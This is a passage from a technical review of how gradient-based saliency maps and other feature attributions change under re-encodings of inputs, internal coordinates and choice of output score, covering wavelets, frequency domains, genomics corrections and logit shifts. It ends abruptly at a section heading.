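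Raw gradients passed the test because it used shifts, but they would have failed with a change of scale. Suppose someone multiplies each pixel by its own constant c and divides the matching weights by c. The predictions stay the same, but a pixel's slope changes from g to g/c, so choosing c = g/s gives it any nonzero slope s. For example, a factor of 3 turns a slope of 0.6 into 0.2. Someone could use this to draw a cat in the raw gradient map of a chosen picture, wherever the original slopes are nonzero. Gradient times input would not change, because the pixel's value is multiplied by the same factor that divides its slope.

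### Translating the baseline

Integrated gradients can give the same attributions after an input is shifted or rescaled if the baseline is transformed along with it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance. It requires that an input's zero point and units not affect its attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the same condition, with the input, the baseline and the model all transformed together.

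Suppose a model's output rises by 0.9 for each degree Celsius, the input is 25 °C and the baseline is 15 °C. The attribution is 10 × 0.9 = 9. In Fahrenheit, the slope is 0.5 per degree, the input is 77 and the baseline is 59, so the attribution is still 18 × 0.5 = 9. Gradient times input gives 22.5 in Celsius but 38.5 in Fahrenheit, because its implicit baseline is the number 0, and 0 °F is colder than 0 °C. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proves the general result by the same cancellation. When a change of units stretches an input by a factor c, every slope along the path is divided by c and the distance from the baseline is multiplied by c, so the attribution stays the same.

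The checkerboard and the cat therefore would not have appeared if the researchers had added the pattern to the baseline as well as to the picture. The failure still matters because software that always uses zero as the baseline won't make this correction, and a user who sees only the finished map can't tell that it was needed.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) studied how ordinary data preparation affects attributions. They simulated data in which twelve inputs had equal and known effects, trained networks on the data, and measured how well each input's attributions tracked its true effects. For continuous inputs, they compared no scaling, division by the largest absolute value, and standardisation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They repeated each setting 200 times.

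With standardised inputs, most methods that aim to divide up the prediction agreed well with the true effects. When the inputs were unscaled or divided by their largest value, the methods with a zero baseline agreed less well and became less stable, especially when the effects were nonlinear. Using the average input as the baseline fixed this. Each kind of scaling used newly trained networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoding as cleanly as the bias correction does, but the networks with continuous inputs performed about equally well.

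Plain gradients tracked the effects poorly under every kind of scaling. This is expected, since a linear effect has the same slope in every case, however large its contribution. In a separate test where only half of twenty inputs mattered, plain gradients separated the two halves almost perfectly when the effects were linear. That test depends mainly on which slopes are close to zero, and rescaling an input can't make a zero slope nonzero.

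Affine scale invariance covers only re-encodings of the form cx + d. Re-encoding the inputs as logarithms can change integrated gradients even when the baseline is converted correctly. For the function x₁x₂, the output rises from 1 at the baseline (1, 1) to 8 at the input (2, 4), and integrated gradients assign 2.5 of this rise to x₁ and 4.5 to x₂. In logarithmic coordinates, they assign 2.33 and 4.67. The endpoints are the same, but a straight line between them in one set of coordinates is a curve in the other, so the method averages the gradient over different inputs.

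Sundararajan and Najmi's preferred method, baseline Shapley, doesn't have this problem. It switches the inputs one by one from their baseline values to their actual values and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. In the example, it gives attributions of 2.5 and 4.5 in both sets of coordinates, because it uses only the outputs at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 4), and the new encoding doesn't change them.

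### What happens to necessity

A test of individual necessity uses even fewer outputs: the one for the original input and the one after the replacement. Suppose a re-encoding treats each input separately, so that the new input i is zᵢ = φᵢ(xᵢ) for some invertible function φᵢ. The function may be a shift, a change of units, a logarithm or anything else that never gives two values the same code. If the replacement for xᵢ was r, its translation is φᵢ(r). Replacing zᵢ with φᵢ(r), and leaving the others alone, gives

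F(z with zᵢ = φᵢ(r)) = f(x with xᵢ = r)

The two tests therefore always agree, even if the re-encoding isn't smooth. For example, if setting a person's height to 1.7 metres changes the network's decision, so does setting it to 170 centimetres.

| Method | Shift | Change of units | Logarithm | Mixing of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Gradient times input | changes | same | changes | changes |
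| Integrated gradients, baseline translated | same | same | can change | new variables, same total |
| Replacing one input, replacement translated | same | same | same | new variables |

This protection depends on translating the replacement value into each network's encoding. Someone who set an input pixel to 0 for both of the networks built by Kindermans and colleagues would turn it black for one and white for the other, and could easily reach different conclusions about whether each network needed it.

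When the replacement is a distribution of values, the whole distribution has to be translated into the new encoding. The earlier model that answers "yes" if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5 had necessity scores of 0.89 and 0.5 at (1, 1), with new values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each input is re-encoded as its square and the new values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores become 0.79 and 0.25, because more of the new values now correspond to large values of x. "Spread evenly" means something different in each encoding, just as "a step of 1" does for gradients. A measure of how often a replacement changes the decision therefore depends on the encoding, unless researchers define the distribution independently of it.

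When a re-encoding mixes inputs, a test of one new variable may not correspond to a test of any single original variable. At (1, 1), neither input of min(1, x₁ + x₂) is individually necessary relative to 0, but the pair is jointly necessary. In terms of the sum s and the difference t, the function is min(1, s) and the input is s = 2, t = 0. Setting s to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so s is individually necessary, while t is not necessary. This is consistent with the earlier result because setting s to 0 while t stays at 0 sets both x₁ and x₂ to 0, which is the joint test in the original encoding.

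The same thing happens with real data. In *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap*, Scheffel and Sihag (2026) studied a network that estimates a person's age from the thickness of 68 regions of the brain's surface. The brain age gap is how far this estimate, after a correction, exceeds what is normal for the person's age. Among 464 people with mild cognitive impairment, the gap grew 0.375 years per year faster in those with deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, than in those without.

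Scheffel and Sihag used integrated gradients to divide this difference among the network's inputs. When the regions were the coordinates, no region accounted for more than 7.7 percent of it. They then rotated the coordinates to match the patterns in which the regions' thicknesses vary together across people. In these coordinates, the leading pattern accounted for 83.2 percent. The network, the path from the baseline and the total difference were the same in both calculations.

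They also set the leading pattern to its reference value in every scan and left the other patterns unchanged, which reduced the difference between the groups from 0.375 to 0.062. When they kept only that pattern, the difference was 0.296. The network therefore needed the leading pattern for most of the difference between groups, though not necessarily for any single prediction. The pattern has a positive coefficient for every region, so removing it changes the thickness of all 68 at once. A network can rely heavily on such a pattern and only slightly on any one region, which a reader who saw only the regional map could easily miss.

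Philosophers of science have met the same problem outside machine learning. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers what happens when we replace one set of variables for a causal system with a different but equivalent set. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, takes this work to suggest that there is no single correct set, and extends it to linear models in general. He then examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose a set. James Woodward agrees that causal conclusions depend on the choice of variables but argues that some choices are better than others.

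Total cholesterol is a standard example of a badly chosen causal variable. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes changing a person's total cholesterol as an ambiguous intervention. The total includes LDL, which people usually associate with a higher risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they associate with a lower one. Suppose a network computes a risk score of LDL − HDL. Raising the total by 10 raises the score by 10 if HDL stays fixed, lowers it by 10 if LDL stays fixed, and leaves it unchanged if the difference stays fixed. The question of whether the network needed "total cholesterol" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which other coordinate is held fixed. An invertible re-encoding always specifies that coordinate, which removes the ambiguity, but the answer then depends on which coordinate was chosen.

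### When a changed map is an error

Kindermans and colleagues treat a changed map as a false attribution if the transformation had no effect on the model. Koenen and Wright emphasise instead that attributions with different baselines are answers to different questions. Both positions are reasonable, and we can often decide between them by stating the question without mentioning the encoding.

The question "How much would the score change if this pixel were black?" has one answer for a given network and picture, regardless of the encoding. If a method meant to answer it gives different results in the two MNIST encodings, at least one result is wrong. The question "How much does the score change per unit of height?" is incomplete without a named unit. Slopes of 2 per metre and 0.02 per centimetre are both correct, but neither shows whether height matters more or less than weight without a metric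 for comparing changes in the two.

The planted cat is an error by this standard. Gradient times input compares each pixel with 0. After the shift, 0 stands for a brightness that varies across pixels in a pattern that depends on the cat. The scores are arithmetically correct for that comparison, but they will mislead anyone who reads the map as showing which parts of the digit mattered.

A map of brain regions and a map of patterns across regions score different variables, so using mixed coordinates usually changes the question rather than making the answer wrong. People go wrong when they compare scores across such maps as if the variables were the same. This can also happen with methods that don't use gradients. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine choices, such as representing age as a histogram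 or encoding race in a particular way, can alter the importance that SHAP assigns to these features. They warn that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. Unlike a change of units, grouping ages into ranges discards information, so it can't be undone, and a network that receives only the ranges can't respond to differences within them.

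## The view that a better representation repairs the map

Re-encoding an input can reorder its saliency map, so a map may be misleading only because it uses the wrong variables. Pixels and time points are convenient for storing data, but a network may respond to textures or rhythms that span many of them. Some researchers therefore keep the gradient and change the variables, hoping the map will then match what the network uses. They have tried this with photographs, sound, medical recordings and DNA.

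### Wavelets for photographs

A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular size and position. Any photograph is a sum of such ripples, each multiplied by a number called its coefficient. Large ripples form the broad shapes, and small ones form edges and texture. Kasmi and colleagues argue that a pixel map shows only where a network is sensitive, while a map of wavelet coefficients also shows what kind of detail it is sensitive to.

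To draw such a map, a program converts the photograph into coefficients, converts them back into pixels, and runs the network on those pixels without retraining it. The backward pass then continues one step past the pixels, to the coefficients. This step applies the transformation rule automatically and gives a derivative for every coefficient.

A two-pixel example shows what a wavelet representation can add. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, replaces neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ with their brightness, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and their contrast, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Suppose one network computes 3(x₁ + x₂) and another computes 3(x₁ − x₂). Their pixel gradients are (3, 3) and (3, −3), so their absolute-value maps are identical. In wavelet coordinates, the gradients are (4.24, 0) and (0, 4.24), so the maps show that the first network responds to brightness and the second to contrast. The signed pixel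 gradients contain the same information, but the usual map loses it by taking absolute values.

Kasmi and colleagues tested two versions of their method on 1,000 photographs and four networks. One version uses SmoothGrad and the other uses integrated gradients. In the insertion test, a program starts from an input of zeros, restores the features in order of their scores, and tracks the probability of the class. In the deletion test, it starts from the full photograph and sets the top-ranked features to zero first. A good ranking gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The averages over the four networks were:

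| Method | Variables | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | wavelets | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | wavelets | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 |

The plain pixel gradient scored 0.025 in the last column, and Grad-CAM scored 0.107. The improvements from wavelets are large, but they come mostly from insertion, as Kasmi and colleagues also note. Insertion is closer to a test of sufficiency, and deletion is closer to a test of joint necessity. Wavelets improved the deletion score of integrated gradients and slightly worsened that of SmoothGrad. Neither wavelet version beat its pixel counterpart on another measure, the correlation between the scores of a set of features and the drop in output when those features are set to zero.

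The insertion test may also favour wavelets regardless of how the components are ranked, because a few large wavelets already make a blurred but recognisable picture, while a few scattered pixels on an empty background don't. On a collection of environmental sounds, the two wavelet versions did worse than ordinary integrated gradients, scoring 0.20 and 0.18 for insertion minus deletion compared with 0.26.

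### Frequencies for time series

The case for changing variables is stronger for recordings, because a single moment of a sound or a heartbeat means little to anyone. Take a recording of 100 time points that contains one pure wave of height 1, repeated five times, and a network that computes how strongly the recording oscillates at that frequency:

f = (2/100) × Σₙ xₙ cos(2π × 5n/100)

The network's output for this wave is 1. The slope with respect to any single time point is at most 0.02, and setting any one of them to 0 lowers the output by at most 0.02. A saliency map over time shows a faint band at every peak and trough. In a frequency representation, the height of the wave is a single coordinate with a slope of 1, and setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, because the evidence that was spread across the time points is concentrated there. Setting the height to 0 changes nearly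 all the time points at once, so it is a joint test of the original variables.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand to check a frequency map against a known mechanism. The network separates waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 cycles per second, and another passes those above. A ReLU then sets the negative half of each filtered wave to zero, and the network averages the result. If the wave has height a and the filter multiplies it by b, the output is ab/π.

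Their method, cross-domain integrated gradients, computes integrated gradients in any coordinates the user chooses, as long as the conversion to them is invertible and differentiable. Each frequency takes two numbers to describe, because a wave has a timing as well as a height, so the method adds the attributions of both. With silence as the baseline, it attributes the whole output, ab/π, to the frequency present. Removing that frequency changes the output by the same amount, so the attribution correctly measures necessity here. The time map for the same network highlighted only moments at regular intervals.

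*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same change of variables by adding two layers in front of a trained network. The first converts the recording into frequencies, and the second converts it back. The network still receives the original recording, so its predictions stay the same, but any attribution method can now score the frequencies between the two layers. The paper mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input.

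They tested this on artificial signals of 2,560 time points, each a mixture of waves with some noise. A network had to identify which of four particular frequencies were present, and it was right 99.9 percent of the time. With LRP, gradient times input or integrated gradients, 94 percent of the positive score fell on the correct frequencies, compared with 51 percent for the plain gradient. With louder noise, these figures fell to 80 and 46 percent.

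The plain gradient does badly even in the right variables because it describes how the output would respond if a wave grew, whether or not the recording contains that wave. Multiplying by the input removes the waves that are absent. The same weakness appeared in a network that recognises spoken digits. Vielhaben and colleagues added the top-ranked features to silence, where a high score is good, and deleted them from the recording, where a low score is good:

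| Method | Adding, time points | Adding, frequencies | Deleting, time points | Deleting, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Switching to frequencies made the plain gradient worse on both tests. It considerably improved gradient times input and integrated gradients on the test that adds features, but barely changed their results on the test that deletes them, much as with the wavelets. Vielhaben and colleagues caution against comparing domains too closely, because zeroing a time point distorts a recording differently than zeroing a frequency does.

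Frequency maps can still show reliance that a time map hides. In another experiment, the researchers added noise only to recordings of the word "zero" before training. The resulting network labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit the speaker had said, so it relied on the noise. Its time map differed from a normal network's mainly by giving some weight to the silence before and after the word. Its frequency map concentrated on the band below 50 cycles per second, where the noise was.

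The best evidence that a frequency map can track necessity comes from a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Kechris and colleagues deleted the 3 percent of frequencies with the highest scores, which moved the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute across 15 people. Deleting the same number of frequencies at random moved it by 8.5. Since both tests deleted frequencies, the difference must come from the ranking. Deleting the top 3 percent of time points moved the estimate by only 10 beats per minute, but that could be because the ranking was worse or because deleting time points affects the network differently from deleting frequencies.

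### Whether frequencies have a natural zero

Some supporters argue that frequencies also solve the problem of choosing a baseline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* that no pixel value stands for absence, but that setting a wave's strength to zero removes it from the picture, because a picture is a sum of waves.

The point about sums applies equally to pixels, since a picture is also a sum of single-pixel images and setting a pixel to zero deletes one of them. But the claim about absence has some merit. Adding a constant to every pixel value changes which shade zero represents, but it changes only one frequency component, the average brightness. For every other frequency, zero still means that the wave is absent. This doesn't establish whether the network can sensibly handle a picture with a wave removed.

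Their own method adjusts the photograph by gradient descent to reduce the network's error, then ranks each frequency by how well it survives the adjustment. They scored methods on small photographs by the difference between deleting the top-ranked features first and deleting the bottom-ranked ones first. With a ResNet, their method scored 6.59 and the best pixel method scored 2.87. But ranking the frequencies by their strength in the photograph, without using the network, scored 6.34. Most of the improvement over pixels therefore came from the choice of variables and the way natural pictures concentrate their energy in a few frequencies. A ranking that ignores the network can't show how one network's reliance differs from another's.

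### The one-hot correction for DNA

In DNA, a change of variables can remove a specific and well-understood error. In the usual one-hot encoding, the four numbers for each letter always add up to 1, in the training data and the test data alike, so training does not determine how the network behaves when they add up to anything else. Suppose we add a term to a trained network f at one position:

f + c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

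The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so all predictions stay the same for any c. But all four partial derivatives at that position rise by c, so a large enough c makes an irrelevant position the brightest on the map.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part. The points whose four values add up to 1 form a flat surface in four-dimensional space. The direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1, is n = (½, ½, ½, ½). The part of the gradient G that points off the surface is (G · n)n. Since G · n is half the sum of the four derivatives, each entry of (G · n)n is a quarter of that sum, which is their mean, μ. Subtracting this part leaves

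corrected derivative = original derivative − μ

If the derivatives for A, C, G and T are (5, 3, 3, 3), their mean is 3.5, and subtracting it gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Most of the size of the original derivatives comes from the shared component, along which the data never vary, so they make the network look strongly sensitive to every letter. If all four derivatives are equal, the correction reduces them to zero, which removes the false highlights that a map like Dey's can contain.

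The correction doesn't alter any estimated mutation effect, because μ cancels. Changing A to C has an estimated effect of 3 − 5 = −2 before the correction and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 after it. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that running the network on the mutated sequence needs no correction either, since every mutated sequence is still valid DNA.

To test the correction, they generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and planted known protein binding patterns in them. They trained four network designs, each from 50 different random initialisations, and measured how closely the maps matched the planted patterns. The correction consistently improved the match on three measures of similarity, for plain gradients as well as for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a version that averages over several baselines. The corrected maps showed more accurately where the patterns were, but this is only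 indirect evidence of which patterns a given network needed.

They also measured the angle between each position's gradient and the surface. The angles centred on zero, but 20–40 percent of positions had angles above 30 degrees, 10–20 percent above 45, and 5–15 percent above 60. At 60 degrees, the off-data part makes up three quarters of the gradient's squared length. The angle in the example above is 76 degrees. Networks that started training with larger random weights had more of this error, which supports the idea that it is left over from initialisation.

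Subtracting the mean removes only some of the arbitrariness. Real sequences occupy only the four corners of the surface, where one value is 1, so the data don't constrain the function between them. For example, the term c × x_A × x_C is zero at every corner, so adding it to the network doesn't change the output for any real sequence. But at a position with the letter A, it raises the derivative for C by c and changes the estimated effect of mutating A to C by the same amount, even after the correction. Majdandzic and colleagues also warn that their correction can't remove errors from other sources.

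### Directions in which real data vary

Photographs obey no rule as simple as four numbers adding up to 1, but most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs seem to lie close to a thin curved surface among them. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. The directions in which a picture can change slightly and still look real form its tangent space. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in the tangent space. They measure this as

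fraction in tangent space = length of the part in the tangent space / length of the whole attribution

If the gradient is (3, 4) and real data vary only in the first coordinate, the gradient's projection onto the tangent space is 3/5 as long as the gradient. Even for a random direction, this fraction is about √(k/d) when real data vary in k directions among d pixels.

Nobody knows the exact surface for real photographs, so the researchers used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. For handwritten digits, they generated new pictures from lists of 10 numbers. The tangent space of those pictures can be computed exactly from the derivatives of the generating network. The pictures had 1,024 pixels, so a random direction would have a fraction of about 0.1.

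On all six datasets, plain gradients lay in the tangent space more than random directions would, but less than gradient times input, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. In a user study with small photographs, participants judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient 217 times, and the reverse 36 times. The average fraction in the tangent space was 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the plain gradient. When participants compared the two parts of a single attribution for a digit, they chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part.

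Training can also raise the fraction. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, raised the average fraction for digits from 0.31 to 0.68. High accuracy alone does not guarantee a high fraction, since Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no errors and still have gradients that lie in the tangent space for nearly half of the data and at right angles to it for nearly all of the rest.

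They present the hypothesis as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation, since a random direction from the tangent space looks structured but has nothing to do with the network. One of their results also illustrates this, though they did not intend it to. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how far its accuracy fell. For digits, a ranking based on the tangent space alone identified important pixels better than any of the attribution methods. As with ranking frequencies by strength, a method that uses only the data can do well on such a test. They note that the tangent-space ranking would fail on pictures that also contain an irrelevant object, since the object varies from picture to picture without affecting the label.

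A more basic disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Bordt and colleagues hold that the part of an attribution outside the tangent space is not an explanation, even if the network is highly sensitive to it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which natural changes to a picture would matter. But the network also responds to unnatural changes, which matter to someone worried about tampered images, so a map of its reliance that leaves them out is incomplete.

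### Binned ages and merged categories

In tables of personal data, analysts often sort ages into ranges or merge small categories. The main studies of how this affects explanations apply SHAP and LIME, which are not gradient methods, to models built from decision trees. The outputs of these models are flat between sudden jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The results concern the wider claim that representation shapes explanations, but they are not measurements of saliency maps.

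When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each version of the data, sorting ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. The retrained models may have relied on age to different degrees, but even with the model fixed, sorting ages into 12 equal ranges moved one person's age from first place to fifth. On data about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

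Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared SHAP and LIME under stricter controls. Patel trained one random forest to predict income, kept it fixed, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people under six conditions, with ages sorted into 3, 5 or 10 ranges in two different ways. SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so Patel also reran each on unchanged data to see how much its scores varied by chance. SHAP's score for age moved by more than this in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two.

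The rankings barely changed, with a median correlation above 0.979 between old and new and the same top three inputs. However, 45–94 percent of people had a large change in SHAP's score for age without any change in the predicted class. These findings are compatible with the larger shifts that Hwang and colleagues found, since the datasets and models differed and a median can hide big changes for a few people. A reader who relies on the size of the scores could therefore reach a different conclusion even when the order of the inputs stays almost the same.

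Patel also shows that a changed score need not be an error, because grouping ages into ranges changes the model's effective input while the model stays fixed. With three equal ranges, the model receives 29.2 as the age of everyone under 41.3. For the version of SHAP in the study, explaining a 40-year-old after grouping is exactly the same as explaining the original model for someone aged 29.2, using a comparison group whose ages have been grouped in the same way.

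### Why a clear map need not show necessity

Rotating the input coordinates can make any nonzero gradient look perfectly clear without changing the predicted effect of any small input change. If the gradient is (3, 4), rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along it turns the gradient into (5, 0). The same method works for a photograph with a million pixels, and for a network with random weights. The new map has one bright entry and is dark everywhere else, but the bright coordinate is a mixture of the original inputs, in the direction where the output rises fastest.

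Nothing in the network rules out such coordinates. An engineer can adjust the first layer to receive the rotated coordinates instead of pixels, with identical predictions, so pixels aren't special just because the network receives them. The reasons for preferring one representation have to come from outside the network, such as knowledge of how the signal arises or of which changes people can make. A doctor, for example, has good reason to think of a pulse in terms of frequencies. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain will produce clean-looking maps that may mislead.

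Even within one family of methods, no representation is best for every dataset. In one comparison, maps were scored by how far predictions moved as features were replaced. On one dataset, ordinary frequencies scored 0.21 and the cepstrum, a transform based on the logarithm of the frequency spectrum, scored 1.18. On another, frequencies scored 0.77 and the cepstrum 0.24. The choice of wavelet matters in a similar way, because Haar wavelets bring out sharp edges while the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out texture.

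Readers can easily mistake a detailed map for a list of what the network needs. Kasmi and colleagues describe one map as showing that a network needs fine texture, contours and coarse edges to recognise an elephant. In a separate experiment, they searched for coefficients they could remove without lowering the class score, and set up to 90 percent of all coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients were therefore sufficient to maintain the score when the others were zero, and the removed ones were not jointly necessary. This does not show that the network needed the remaining coefficients, since a different selection might have worked as well.

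Kechris and colleagues tested a network that detects epileptic seizures from scalp electrodes. They separated the recordings into statistically independent sources, a natural representation for this data, and scored each source. Keeping only the top-ranked source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source. Deleting only the top-ranked source changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random one. The top source was nearly sufficient for the network's output, but the network kept much of that output without it.

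## Same predictions, different gradients: the choice of output and internal coordinates

Computing a gradient requires choosing an output to differentiate as well as the inputs to differentiate with respect to. Engineers can express the same prediction as a logit, a probability or a difference between logits, and switching between these can change a saliency map completely, even when the input's representation stays the same. They can also rewrite a network's internal weights without changing any prediction. This doesn't alter the saliency map, but it alters other gradients that people use as evidence of importance.

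### Adding the same amount to every logit

Suppose someone adds the same quantity h(x), which may depend on the input, to every logit. In the softmax, every exponential then grows by the factor exp(h(x)), and the factor cancels:

exp(z_c + h) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + h) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The probabilities stay the same for every input, whatever function h is, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇h.

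For example, suppose a network has two logits, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = −x₁, so its output does not depend on x₂. At the input (0.5, 1) the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.73. The gradient of z₁ is (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 5.5 and 4.5. The probability is still 0.73, but the gradient of z₁ is now (1, 5), so the saliency map shows x₂ five times as bright as x₁. Adding −x₁ to both original logits instead makes z₁ zero for every input, so its map is blank even though the class probabilities still depend on x₁ alone.

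Interventions have the same weakness if we measure their effect on a single logit. After we add 5x₂, setting x₂ to 0 lowers z₁ from 5.5 to 0.5 but leaves the probability at 0.73. So x₂ is necessary for the logit but not for the probability or the decision. The gradient (1, 5) is correct for the logit, but it is a mistake to treat one logit as the network's answer.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a network that classifies photographs. They added up the activations in the upper-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. In the Grad-CAM maps they drew from the logits for a photograph of a soccer ball, the highlight for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the upper-left corner. The highlight for "maze", which had been on lines in the grass, moved to the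 same corner. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change. The paper shows only a few pictures, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged for any picture.

Someone who downloaded the altered network would struggle to notice the change, because its predictions are identical. Further training would not remove the change either, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has zero derivative with respect to the shared amount. Lerma and Lucas point out that a shared amount could also arise by accident and persist through training.

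### Why ordinary maps look structured

If training leaves this part of the logits free, it is surprising that logit maps of ordinary networks so often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggested an explanation. We can read a classifier's logits as a model of what pictures of each class look like. If all classes are equally common, this model gives a picture x the density

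p(x | class c) = exp(z_c(x)) / constant

Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the usual softmax probabilities. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant:

∇ log p(x | class c) = ∇z_c(x)

On this reading, a pixel is bright in the logit map if changing it would make the picture much more or less typical of the class. Such a pixel may not help to distinguish the class from others. For example, a feature typical of both dogs and cats can be bright in both maps without affecting which of the two the network chooses. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that logit maps look structured when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of pictures.

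They tested the idea on small photographs from 100 classes. They trained one network with score matching, which pushes the logit gradients towards those of the real distribution and should therefore improve the resemblance. They trained another with a reversed version meant to worsen it, and a third with a simple penalty on large gradients. To check the implicit models, they generated pictures by following each network's logit gradients from random starting pictures, then ran a separate classifier on the results. It recognised 59 percent of the pictures from the ordinary network, 73 percent after score matching, 16 percent after the reversed version and 80 percent after the gradient penalty.

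The maps followed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest, the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the network trained with the reversed version kept the least. Those networks might cope better with replaced pixels, so the researchers also used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the ordinary network. It kept more accuracy with maps from the score-matched and penalised networks than with its own.

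These results support a link between the implicit model and how the map looks. But the gradient penalty generated recognisable pictures at least as well as score matching did, without trying to match the data distribution, so smoother gradients may be part of the explanation. It is also odd that another network's gradients should be a better guide to what the ordinary network relied on. The test may partly reward maps for locating the object, as similar tests did when rankings that used only the data scored well.

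Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, because the change in a logit reflects the classifier's implicit model of the pictures.

### Differentiating probabilities or logit differences

The remedy is to differentiate a score that the shared term cannot affect. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, and

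∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) × ∇(z₁ − z₂)

In the earlier example, adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves their difference at 2x₁. The gradient of the difference is still (2, 0), and the gradient of the probability is still (0.39, 0).

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extend this to any number of classes. The gradient of the probability of class c is

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) × [∇z_c − Σₖ αₖ∇zₖ], where αₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_c)

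and the sum runs over the other classes. The weights αₖ add up to 1, so ∇h cancels inside the bracket. The bracket is the target's logit map minus a weighted average of its rivals' maps, in which likelier rivals count for more. Wang and Wang call it the weighted contrast.

A photograph of a black-footed albatross illustrates the difference. The network gave "northern fulmar", a similar seabird, a probability of 0.731 and "albatross" only 0.221. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "albatross" should give negative scores to regions that count against that answer, but blurring the negative regions cut the albatross probability to below 0.05. Most of the bird raised the logits for both species, but raised the fulmar's more. Blurring the regions that were negative under the weighted contrast raised the albatross probability to 0.835.

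Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments and found the same pattern across many bird photographs. They chose pictures where the second-likeliest class had a probability above 0.1. Counting only the top two classes, the second class's share averaged 0.288. They then blurred everything except the regions with negative Grad-CAM scores for that class, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 0.402 with logit maps but fell to 0.199 with the weighted contrast.

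Shrikumar and colleagues suggested another way to cancel the shared term, which is to subtract the average contribution over all classes from each class's contribution. The result is independent of h, but that does not make it a good guide to the probability. Using nine networks, Eriksson and his co-authors changed every pixel slightly in the direction given by different maps. Following either the weighted contrast or the difference between the target and its strongest rival raised the target's probability and the accuracy. Following either the plain logit map or the logit map minus the average of the others mainly raised the logit. With many classes, the average depends little on the one or two rivals that could actually win.

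The choice of score is easy to overlook because software often makes it automatically. Wang and Wang note that classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually output logits rather than probabilities. Popular explanation tools therefore often explain a logit, even when they use methods such as integrated gradients, whose inventors applied them to the probability.

### The cost of using probabilities

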